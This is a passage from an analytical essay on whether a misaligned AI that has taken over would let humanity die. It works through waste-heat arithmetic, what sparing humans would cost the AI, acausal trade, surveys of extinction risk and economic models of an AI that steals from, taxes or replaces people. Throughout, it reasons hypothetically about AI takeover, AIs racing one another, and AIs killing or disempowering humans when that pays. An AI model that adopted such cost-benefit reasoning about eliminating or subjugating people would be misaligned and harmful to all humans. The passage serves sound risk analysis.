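MIRI thinks this could happen "within a few months", because fast-multiplying machinery would give off waste and heat. The heat is fairly easy to calculate, because nearly all the energy that anyone uses ends up as heat. World energy supply was just over 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget* says that the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, which comes to about 122,000 terawatts over the whole surface. The number of doublings n before waste heat equals a share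 s of absorbed sunlight is

n = log₂(s × 122,000 / 19)

This gives 6.0 doublings for 1% and 12.7 for 100%. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, supply a formula for the warming:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

Here T₀ is the Earth's present average temperature, about 288 kelvin or 15°C, Q is the waste heat and F is the absorbed sunlight. The fourth root is there because a warmer planet radiates far more heat into space. Combining the two formulas gives this timetable:

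| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Average warming | Doublings from 2025 | Doubling every year | Doubling every ten years | At 2025's growth of 1.7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7°C | 6.0 | 6 years | 60 years | about 250 years |
| 9% | 6°C | 9.1 | 9 years | 91 years | about 375 years |
| 72% | 42°C | 12.2 | 12 years | 122 years | about 500 years |
| 100% | 54°C | 12.7 | 13 years | 127 years | about 520 years |

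The middle rows show thresholds that Balbi and Lingam take from earlier research. Rapid warming of about 6°C might make ecosystems collapse worldwide. At about 42°C the Earth could enter a "moist greenhouse" state, in which it may lose much of its water. They also cite an estimate that warming of 12°C would make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans. By the same arithmetic, reaching 12°C takes about ten doublings.

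If energy use doubled every year, there would be very little warning. After six years the waste heat would amount to 2.4 watts per square metre, slightly less than the 2.7 that Balbi and Lingam give for today's man-made greenhouse effect. After nine years it would be enough to threaten most ecosystems, and after twelve the planet would be nearing the moist greenhouse. The formula gives the Earth's eventual temperature, so the oceans would delay the warming somewhat. With a doubling time of ten years, the AI would have most of a century to move its heavy industry into space, so if people died of the heat anyway, it would be because the AI didn't bother to move it.

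MIRI's timetable of a few months would require much faster growth. To reach 6°C of warming in three months, energy use would have to double every ten days, even if the AI began with the entire world's energy supply. If it began with a single one-gigawatt site, it would need about 14 more doublings to match that supply, so its energy use would have to double every four days. Bacteria can grow that fast, but today's factories can't. MIRI envisions small self-replicating machines or engineered microorganisms, and its timetable depends on them, though the general claim that unchecked growth on the Earth's surface eventually kills people does not.

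It doesn't depend much on efficiency either. If only a tenth of the energy became waste heat, each row of the table would come a little over three doublings later. The source of the energy matters more. Nuclear and fossil power add heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, and add heat only by absorbing light that the surface used to reflect. Perfectly black panels covering the entire planet would warm it by about 27°C, according to Balbi and Lingam's formulas. But the panels would take the land and light that crops need, so people would starve well before the heat reached that level.

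Growth on this scale would happen only if nobody with power wanted to stop it. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would slow an AI very little, so even a faint preference for doing so might be enough. Christiano worries most about war between AIs, which he considers the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If several AIs are fighting over resources, one that grows a few days faster could end up with a much larger share, so any AI that paused for the sake of humans might lose too much to its rivals. Soares doesn't expect long resource wars, because he thinks one AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, the winner would have less reason to hurry, which weakens the case for accidental extinction unless the winner cares nothing for people.

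Industrial growth would cause extinction only if it continued on Earth until even the coldest regions became unlivable, or until it had taken all the land and light that people need. With warming between 6°C and 42°C, billions could die while some people survived near the poles or in shelters. Extinction would also require that nobody able to keep those shelters running was willing to do so. An AI with no concern for people and nothing to gain from them would be unwilling, which is why Greenblatt, who thinks extinction is unlikely overall, still considers industrial expansion the most likely way it would happen.

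### Goals about people

Developers train AI systems on human writing and human judgements, so nearly everything the systems learn involves people. Some of a system's final goals might therefore be about people. Greenblatt mentions an AI that rewires everyone's brain so that they approve of it. A reader of his notes imagines one that simulates crude copies of humans who constantly tell it "amazing work". Training that rewards a system for pleasing people could produce either goal, but only the first requires living people. Christiano adds that an AI might not like humans very much.

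Yudkowsky and Soares use cases like these against the hope that an AI would care about people a little. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they point out that even conservationists might edit child-killing mosquitoes out of nature if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to edit it. It might grant every human wish, including the first wish for everybody to die, or hold humanity forever to the values of the 2020s. It might also count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* they suggest that an AI that valued humans as relics might keep preserved brains, or only a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged. They offer these as illustrations, since they don't expect an AI to care about people at all.

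Greenblatt thinks goals about people are the least likely of the three routes to kill everyone. He thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something more general than what happens to the particular humans alive at the time. He also can't see why anyone else would pay an AI to harm a group that had already lost all its power, except perhaps to carry out a threat.

His reason is plausible but not decisive, because reflection doesn't always make a goal more general. People who think hard about ethics often come to care about strangers but still love their own children. And if reflection tends to remove a specific wish to harm humans, it might also remove a specific wish to protect them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a wish to protect humans would survive once an AI began to reflect and modify itself. The best answer to this objection is that kindness can be general.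 Another commenter under Soares's post suggests that an AI might learn to leave alone any being whose interests matter morally, without caring about humans in particular. It is harder to think of a general principle that would single out a powerless species for harm, so Greenblatt is probably right about the ranking.

This route leads to extinction only if the AI can satisfy its goal better with no living humans, either because it wants them gone or because it prefers substitutes such as simulations or records. Greenblatt defines death more broadly. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires them into very different people without their informed consent, or uploads them to a computer against their considered wishes, and he would call it extinction if this happened to everyone. In the ordinary sense, humans would not be extinct if people with rewired brains were still alive. An AI whose goal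 required living humans would have a strong reason to keep them alive, even if they found their lives unbearable.

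## What it would cost an AI to leave humans alive, and whether it would pay

An AI that had already taken over could keep humanity alive with a tiny share of its resources. People who expect extinction and people who don't roughly agree on the size of that share, but they disagree about whether the AI would have any reason to use it that way.

### The price of a month's delay

An AI that left humans alive would mainly lose time. If it cared only about growth, it would cover the Earth with industry as fast as it could. To keep people alive, it would have to build shelters for them first, or hold back until it could move its dirtiest work into space. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, guesses that this would slow its growth by less than a month, and thinks it very likely that the delay would be under a year. Christiano, replying to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, also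 thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He adds that anyone who shares MIRI's view of how fast such an AI would grow should expect a delay of hours or days.

Delay reduces the resources an AI could collect, because the universe is expanding and galaxies keep passing out of reach of any probe launched from here. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of reachable galaxies falls steadily to zero over ten billion years. That is 120 billion months, so a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 120 billion of everything it could ever collect. Greenblatt's estimate is "well less than one billionth", and Christiano's is between a billionth and a trillionth.

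The resources an AI would need to spare humans depend on what it preserves. Greenblatt thinks that keeping the Earth livable would take more than keeping people alive in shelters, though probably less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Scanning people's brains and running them on computers might take only a trillionth. An AI that wanted to spare humans using as little as possible might therefore boil the oceans and keep everyone in shelters. The small share required is thus a better reason to expect people to survive than to expect the Earth to stay livable.

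### Seventy-seven dollars' worth of sunlight

Yudkowsky reaches a similarly small number by another route in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and could leave a gap so that light still reaches the Earth. The gap would cost the AI the share of the Sun's light that the Earth intercepts. If R is the Earth's radius and D its distance from the Sun, that share is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius D:

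πR² / 4πD² = (R / 2D)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion at the time. The same share of Arnault's fortune is $77, and he would refuse to give a stranger that much.

Yudkowsky is answering people who say that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He doesn't deny that Arnault gives money away, or that he would pay $77 for a biscuit if he wanted one. He argues that how Arnault spends his money depends almost entirely on what he wants, and hardly at all on how much he has. He is right. Because the solar system is large, an AI would give up only a small share of its resources by sparing the Earth, but an AI with no reason to spare it would still be slightly better off taking that share too.

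If the AI did want people to live, it would need very little of the Sun's energy to sustain them. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would run all of humanity. That is roughly one part in 150,000 of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, or less than a tenth of a cent on Arnault's scale. The figure leaves out the considerable energy lost in growing food, but even a thousand times as much would be trivial.

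Christiano thinks the comparison with rich humans favours his side. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on goals most of them care little about, such as protecting obscure species, avoiding killing strangers and, for some, respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Yudkowsky replies that if Arnault gave away $77 at a time, at random, until he was broke, he would make fewer than three billion gifts, and he could spend $77 on far more than three billion things. A mind with many odd little interests would therefore probably still have no interest in leaving humans alive.

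That isn't decisive, because an AI wouldn't draw its interests at random from everything possible. Companies train AI systems on human writing, so an AI is much more likely to take an interest in humans than in most other things that cost $77.

The sunlight argument also assumes that at least one superintelligence will try to capture all the available sunlight. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting this is that a company whose AI went off to live in the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel would consider it a failure and build another. He also compares such systems to Stockfish, a chess program that tries to keep every pawn even though it has no feelings about pawns. A programmer could write a version that gives up a pawn or two once it is sure of winning, but would have to add that behavior deliberately.

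### Where a small motive might come from

An AI might care about people a little. Christiano thinks minds form their preferences in messy ways, and that there are many ways an AI could end up caring slightly about the civilisation that made it. He knows of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would make anyone confident of total indifference. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI wouldn't care at all, but he can't see how anyone gets to 90%.

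Soares replies that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. An unnamed reader of Greenblatt's notes agrees and puts the chance at about 1%. This reader argues that if developers had got that much right, they would probably have prevented the takeover as well.

The reader's argument is weaker than it looks because it treats alignment as something developers either achieve or miss altogether. They could fail to make an AI obey them and still leave it with some reluctance to kill, just as strict parents can raise a disobedient child who wouldn't murder anyone. But nobody has observed a superintelligence, so Christiano bases his case that an AI would care slightly about humans on how minds seem to form in general, and Soares bases his case against it on how easily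 values change in a mind that can rewrite itself.

Other powerful beings could also pay the AI to spare people. In the simplest version, an AI expanding across the galaxies might eventually meet aliens who value living humans enough to buy them. Even if most aliens didn't care, there might be many kinds of them, and a few interested buyers would be enough. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't think this is much of an answer to someone who asks why the AI wouldn't just leave humanity alone.

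A stranger proposal is trade between parties that can never communicate, which philosophers call acausal trade. Suppose another civilisation, out of reach of ours, did keep control of its AI. It might be alien, or human if quantum mechanics means that history has many branches. This civilisation would like AIs everywhere to spare their makers. It can't send them an offer, but it can adopt a policy of spending a little of its wealth on whatever such an AI wants, provided the AI would spare its makers. An AI that took over here could work out that civilisations with this policy probably exist, and that they can predict what it will do. It would then have a reason to spare humans, because those civilisations would give it a little more of what it wants in places it can't reach.

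The AI might not accept that reasoning, but Christiano describes a version that depends on it less. The surviving civilisation could run simulations of AIs that believe they have just won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. A real AI couldn't then be certain that it wasn't in one of these tests. Let q be the probability it gives to being tested, w the reward as a share of what a real victory is worth, and c the cost of sparing people after a real victory. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, sparing people pays when

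q × w > (1 − q) × c

If c is one billionth, a one-in-a-million chance of a test and a reward of 1% are enough, because the left side is then ten times the right.

An AI might also practise evidential cooperation, treating its own choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere choose. It would then be kind to weaker beings partly because that would mean others were probably being kind to what it values. Christiano thinks this is enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a great deal to some evolved civilisation. Soares says the idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has looked at it closely.

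The unnamed reader thinks all this outside help is unlikely. If humanity lost control here, the reader expects that it lost control in nearly every branch of history, so the surviving branches would have little to bargain with. The aliens would also have to care about the loss of humans in particular, and refuse to accept a trillion happy creatures elsewhere as compensation. Greenblatt accepts that most outsiders may have better uses for their wealth, but thinks a modest sum from a tiny fraction of them could be enough.

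The arithmetic supports Greenblatt, since an AI would give up so little by leaving humans alive. It can't show that anyone exists who would give the AI something in return, or that an AI would take them seriously. A commenter under Soares's post calls this kind of reasoning a Hail Mary that has very little to do with anything people do now, and relying on it would be unwise.

### Why a small motive might not be enough

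An impatient AI would lose much more from the delay, by its own reckoning. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of everything, which is 100 million times as much as one part in 120 billion. Even with a discount factor of 0.9999, the loss would be about eight parts in a million. Greenblatt notes that impatience also makes a takeover less likely, because an AI that discounts the future heavily has less to gain from ruling it and more reason to accept a deal from humans now.

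Competition between AIs could mean that an AI has to give up even more to keep humans alive. Suppose two equally strong AIs are doubling their industry every ten days, and one pauses for 30 days to move people to safety. It ends the month an eighth as large as its rival. If they then divide the universe in proportion to their size, it gets a ninth instead of a half. Few AIs that cared only slightly about people would give up that much. If both agreed to pause, each would lose almost nothing, so the danger here comes from AIs that can't make or enforce agreements. The AIs might also make an agreement that covers everything except the humans, who wouldn't be part of the negotiations.

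The AI might also never get round to sparing humans. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on small priorities unrelated to the rest of what they do, even when these need few resources, because they still take somebody's attention. An AI managing an enormous industrial expansion might handle such details better. He considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

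The most serious objection is that an AI could care slightly about humans without devoting even a small share of its resources to them. Someone who cares about ten charities, but wants every pound to do the most good, may give everything to one of them. An AI that adds up value in this way won't set aside a billionth of the universe for humans merely because they account for a billionth of its concern. If a billion galaxies are within reach, that share is a whole galaxy, and the AI will compare leaving it to humans with whatever else it could do with it.

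The reader who doubts that AIs will care gives the example of an AI that counts each human death as −1 and each star it can use for itself as +1,000. This AI would give up at most eight million stars to save eight billion people. If there are a billion galaxies within reach, each with 100 billion stars, and slowing down to spare humanity means losing one part in 120 billion of those stars, the AI would lose more than 800 million. It would therefore let everyone die, although the reader assumes it would slow down.

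Greenblatt's argument holds if a "small motive" means a willingness to give up however many stars it takes to leave humans alive. Many people have such scruples, and wouldn't wipe out an inhabited planet to gain an empty galaxy. But the argument then requires more than a mild preference for having humans around. Either training must produce a scruple about killing, or outsiders must offer the AI enough stars in return.

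### When slight concern does harm

Christiano also says in his reply to Soares that if sparing people takes almost none of an AI's resources, even a tiny preference will outweigh those resources, whether the AI prefers that people live or that they die. An AI might slightly prefer to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, and it could act on that preference as easily as on a kind one.

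Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he doesn't expect this to save anyone. He thinks an AI that preserved humanity might alter it, as conservationists might alter nature, until only an imitation was left, and he counts this as killing the original humans.

An AI that valued some warped version of human life could be worse for people than an indifferent one, because it might keep them alive in misery indefinitely, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to do. Greenblatt accepts that motives left over from training could make the future somewhat worse than an empty one, though he expects much less suffering than a system designed to cause it would produce. He also thinks that if an AI harmed people to carry out a threat, the results would probably be worse than death. His figures for deaths leave out people who survive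 in such conditions, unless the AI has changed them so much that he counts them as dead.

### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt quantifies these considerations, assuming throughout that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He counts any extinction that the takeover causes within 300 years.

1. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85%.
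2. He puts the chance that a small motive fails at about 20%. The small motive therefore exists and works in 85% × 80% = 68% of cases, which he rounds to 70%.
3. He gives a 30% chance that the AI has a large motive, one that would justify spending more than a thousandth of its resources. That would usually overcome impatience or rivalry, so he lowers the failure rate to 15%. The success rate becomes 85% × 85%, or 72%.
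4. That leaves 28% of cases in which nothing protects people from industrial expansion. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, so he puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of people at 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%.

He then adds the other two ways a takeover could kill people, which are motives to harm them and the struggle for power itself.

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
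|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| Motives to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but on average 25% of people die | 5% |
| All causes together | No figure, but on average about 50% of people die | about 25% |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, or 22.5% if the three causes are independent and some cases overlap (1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95). His 25% rounds either figure up. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26 percentage points. The expected death toll is therefore about half of everyone alive, or some four billion people.

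He doesn't explain the fall from 25% to 15% in the last step. The fall matters because he also says that industrial expansion would kill all humans by default if the AI had no motive to spare them. If everyone died in all 28% of the unprotected cases, his total for extinction would be about 34%.

The 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little matters even more. The unnamed reader, who finds the structure of the argument reasonable, can't put that chance higher than 10% to 15%. If it is 12.5% and the failure rate stays at 15%, the chance of a sufficient motive is about 11%. If expansion then leads to extinction in the same proportion of unprotected cases as Greenblatt assumes, the total chance of extinction is about 53%. If it always does, the total is about 90%. Two people can therefore agree on nearly every step and still disagree about whether extinction is the default result of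 a takeover.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort, and such estimates do change. Christiano thinks a takeover is about 50% likely to kill billions, and that Soares doesn't explain why the figure should be 50% instead of 1%. Another commenter in the same thread first estimated a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered the estimate to 20%.

Neither Greenblatt nor Christiano thinks the answer should change what people do about AI, since either figure is intolerable. One commenter told Soares that the answer still matters for honesty, because most people care much more about whether their families will die than about who ends up with distant galaxies. The commenter thought it would be misleading to tell them that death is nearly certain if it isn't, and compared this to climate campaigners claiming that a missed emissions target will kill everyone. Soares,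 who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answered that his post was only about what an indifferent AI would do. He also conceded that he wasn't claiming with high confidence that humans wouldn't get some small future, perhaps in an alien zoo.

### What the surveys measure

Greenblatt's 25% is an estimate of the chance of human extinction if an AI takes over. Most of the estimates in the news don't assume a takeover, and many also include outcomes similar to extinction.

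The best-known numbers come from AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 of them. One question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

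AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. The median doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. About one in ten invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

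Wording strongly affects these answers. In the same survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Since two such similar questions produced answers 56 years apart, the difference between 5% and 10% deserves little weight.

The estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question to people attending an event at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean.

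Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a different question from the 2023 survey. They report that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Extinction is only an example here, so the 38% figure is not specific to it.

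The Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction alone in a forecasting tournament. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports a result of about 3% for extinction caused by AI this century. IDM also reports on a 2026 study in which a panel of 272 experts judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe in that study, so the panel's answers are very weak evidence about extinction.

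Individuals' estimates are just as mixed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates of the probability of "doom", variously defined, from less than 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Yampolskiy, with Christiano at 46% and Yudkowsky above 95%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, September 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" in the very near term of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, rather than of extinction.

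Hubinger is unusually clear about which outcome his figure of more than 10% refers to. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes him as saying that AI "could kill all humans", though he considers the risk from current models low. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the figure is his own and not Anthropic's. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC the same week that 10% within a decade didn't seem unreasonable.

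| Source of the figure | Outcome | Extinction alone? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same | No | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | No | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | No | 10–25% |
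| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | AI causes human extinction this century | Yes | About 3% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Yes | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Yes | 10% "not unreasonable" |

A question that combines extinction with disempowerment can only set an upper limit on a respondent's estimate for extinction, because the combined estimate includes both. If a researcher who answered 10% was thinking only of AI takeovers and accepted Greenblatt's 25% chance that a takeover leads to extinction, that researcher would put the chance of extinction at 2.5%. This is close to the tournament's 3%, though the two groups were different and the match may be a coincidence.

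By the same calculation, Hubinger's figure of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade looks very high. If a takeover has a one-in-four chance of causing extinction, the chance of a takeover in that decade would have to be above 40%. Someone who thinks a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone could reach the same figure with a chance of takeover only a little above 10%.

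## Whether a stronger AI would trade with humans, tax them or replace them

An AI that cared nothing for people, and expected nobody else to reward it for sparing them, might still keep them alive because they produce things it can use. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) works out when such an AI would do this, using what economists have learned about why strong rulers often don't take everything their subjects own.

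### Paperclips need zinc

In Thompson's example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson describes four settings, each with less protection for humans than the one before.

A government can punish the AI for theft, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI will believe the threat only if punishing it would harm people less than tolerating the theft. A government might therefore tolerate small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime.

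Now suppose no government can punish the AI, but people can move some of their zinc production to territories controlled by equally strong AIs. The AI can keep its producers by taking only a small share of their output, since taking everything would drive them away. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

If a single AI dominates the world, people have nowhere to go. But if the AI takes everything they own, they have little reason to produce more, so it may do better to tax them and leave them enough to make work worthwhile. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who thought that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in what the subjects produce.

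The worst case for people is a one-time encounter, in which the AI has a single chance to take what they own and no stake in what they make later. It would seize any surplus it found, so people can produce only what they need to live on and offer to mine more zinc if the AI pays in advance. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. Let E be the value of this trade to the AI, and I the value of ignoring people and looking elsewhere. The AI pays in advance if β ≥ I/E, where β is how much it values zinc delivered later relative to zinc now. If E is 8 and I is 6, β has to be at least 0.75.

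| Setting | The AI's payoffs, from highest to lowest | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Credible sanctions | Stealing unpunished, buying, stealing and paying the penalty | Fear of punishment |
| Rival AIs | Stealing everything, skimming, what remains after people flee, buying | People can leave |
| One dominant AI | Stealing everything, taxing, what remains after production collapses, buying | People would produce less |
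| One-time encounter | Stealing a surplus, buying, ignoring people, stealing from people with almost nothing | People can refuse to produce a surplus |

The last result is the least convincing, because Thompson's AI never threatens people who refuse to work and leaves them in peace if it decides to ignore them. An AI that ignored people could still kill them by covering the Earth in factories.

### Patience and the tax collector

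For a dominant AI, let S be what it gets by stealing everything in the first period, T what it gets each period by taxing, and s what it can steal in each later period once production has collapsed. Let δ be its discount factor, which is closer to 1 the more patient it is. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is the discounted value of the output the AI destroys by taking everything today, and the right side is the extra zinc it gains. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals takes a share or takes everything.

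If S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the AI taxes rather than steals when δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and stealing is worth 28.

In Thompson's model, the worst outcome can therefore happen only if people can't impose credible sanctions, they can't escape, and the AI is short-sighted. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself.

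A long-lived AI could still be impatient. Training might leave it caring mostly about near-term results, and an AI that expects to lose its territory has less reason to look after it. With δ = 0.9 and a 50% chance of losing everything each period, the AI would act as if δ were 0.45, and in this example it would steal. Rivals could therefore make an AI either more or less predatory.

Thompson also warns against deliberately making AIs short-sighted, which some safety researchers have suggested in the hope that such AIs would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. At δ = 0.3, stealing is worth about 10.9 and taxing about 8.6, so a short-sighted AI that already ruled the world would take everything rather than tax. The warning is sound for that case, but a short-sighted AI also has less reason to take over. Developers would have to weigh a smaller chance of a takeover against a worse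 outcome if one happened.

Even when the AI is patient, the model gives people little protection. Thompson says the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education as far as these raised output, and would avoid torture that lowered it. An AI that treated humans this way would disempower them without making them extinct. But it would have no reason to feed anyone who would never produce more than they consume, so a rational AI could let a great many people die.

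### When machines can do the mining

In Thompson's model, a dominant AI can trade, steal or tax, but it can't replace its subjects. Suppose it could clear people off their land and mines and put machines there instead. With invented numbers, let the machines cost 10 to install and yield 8 a period from the start. Replacing people is then worth 8/(1 − δ) − 10. At δ = 0.9, this is 70, more than the 60 from taxing.

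| Discount factor | Stealing | Taxing | Replacing | Best for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 1.4 | Stealing |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 6 | Stealing or taxing |
| 0.7 | 14.7 | 20 | 16.7 | Taxing |
| 0.8 | 18 | 30 | 30 | Taxing or replacing |
| 0.9 | 28 | 60 | 70 | Replacing |
| 0.99 | 208 | 600 | 790 | Replacing |

In Thompson's version, people are always better off when the AI is more patient. Here, more patience protects them only up to 0.8, because beyond that the AI is patient enough to pay for the machines and wait for them to earn back their cost.

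The example doesn't show that replacing people would benefit the AI more in reality. If the machines yielded 5 a period, taxing would beat replacing at every discount factor. The example also assumes that people and machines compete for the same land and ore. If the machines could work elsewhere, perhaps in space, the AI could have both the 8 and the 6.

Replacing people does not necessarily mean killing them, but an AI that had replaced them would no longer gain anything from their work and would need some other reason to let them live. Thompson's hopeful conclusion therefore depends on human output staying worth more to the AI than whatever else it could do with the same resources. He defends this in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage.

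### A gain from trade can still be less than a living

Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than others would, even if they are worse at it. For example, an AI might be able to mine 100 kilograms of zinc or make 1,000 machine parts in an hour, while a person could mine one kilogram or make one part. The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten parts for each kilogram of zinc it mines, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person more than one but fewer than ten parts for each kilogram of zinc, both gain.

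This is why Thompson expects a superintelligence to leave dull work to humans and save its own time for interstellar engineering. The arithmetic is right, but the miner may still not earn enough to live on. In a ten-hour day, the miner earns at most 100 parts. If AIs have bid up the price of land until a day's food costs 150 parts, the miner will starve despite earning up to ten times as much by trading as by making parts alone.

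Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard model of production to show how this might happen. Output is

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

where L is labour, K is capital such as machines and roads, W is land, A is the level of technology, and the positive exponents a, b and c add up to 1. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. If AIs can do any job, building more of them is like adding workers. Suppose they multiply labour and capital by n while the amount of land stays the same. The wage is then multiplied by n⁻ᶜ. With c at 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves the wage unless technology improves enough to make up for it.

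Epoch AI thinks technology might keep wages from falling for years, or even raise them, but not for ever, because physics limits how efficient production can become. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages had a natural floor, because when they fell too low, workers starved, labour became scarce and wages recovered. With AI workers, the floor is the cost of the energy that runs an AI, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person. Epoch AI guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and two in three by 2125. It adds that factors such as customers' preference for dealing with a person and laws protecting human workers could hold wages up.

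Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* describes a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo that reaches a similar result. In the model, wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills. If that cost falls towards zero, comparative advantage does not stop wages from falling with it.

Working horses are the usual warning against relying on comparative advantage. After the car arrived, horses could still pull carts and in principle still had a comparative advantage in something, but fewer and fewer owners found their work worth the expense of feeding and stabling them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, and that no economic law guarantees people enough jobs or a high enough wage. A reply under *AGI will not make labor worthless* adds that the problem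 already exists, since about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet.

Optimists answer that humans, unlike horses, can use machines, own them and spend money. People who own shares in AI companies could live on the profits even if nobody wanted their labour. This is a good answer while humans still make and enforce the laws, but it is of little help after a takeover, when people would own only what the AI let them keep. *Wages under superintelligence* also questions whether people would go on using machines. If a superintelligence could get more out of every unit of capital, it would outbid people for tools, and they would be left with what they could earn without them.

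Thompson's T is what the AI can take from a worker after leaving them enough to live and keep working. Comparative advantage guarantees that a person's work is worth something, but it could still be worth no more than what the person needs to live and keep working. T would then be zero or negative, and a dominant AI would have no reason to tax people rather than remove them.

### Ants and willing servants

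In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) responds to the common argument that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. She thinks humans don't hire ants because they can't explain the job to them, whereas an AI could explain a job to a person. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or carrying glue into cracks. She estimates that a colony of a million would work for about $5 worth of food a day, and could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria for that.

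But being able to talk only helps if people have something to sell. Grace notes that ants can do many things humans can't, and accepts that humans may eventually have no such advantage over AI. She adds that this might not coincide with AI becoming very powerful, a fair point that could matter a great deal in the early years.

The trade in her simplest example might stay worthwhile the longest. If ants could agree to leave a house, the owner wouldn't have to go to the trouble of killing them. People could likewise agree to leave places an AI wanted, but this would be worth something only while they had somewhere else to go and killing them was more trouble than making a deal. Thompson suggests that humans could also pay a self-sufficient AI to pollute less, but it is hard to see what they would pay with, since such an AI needs nothing they have.

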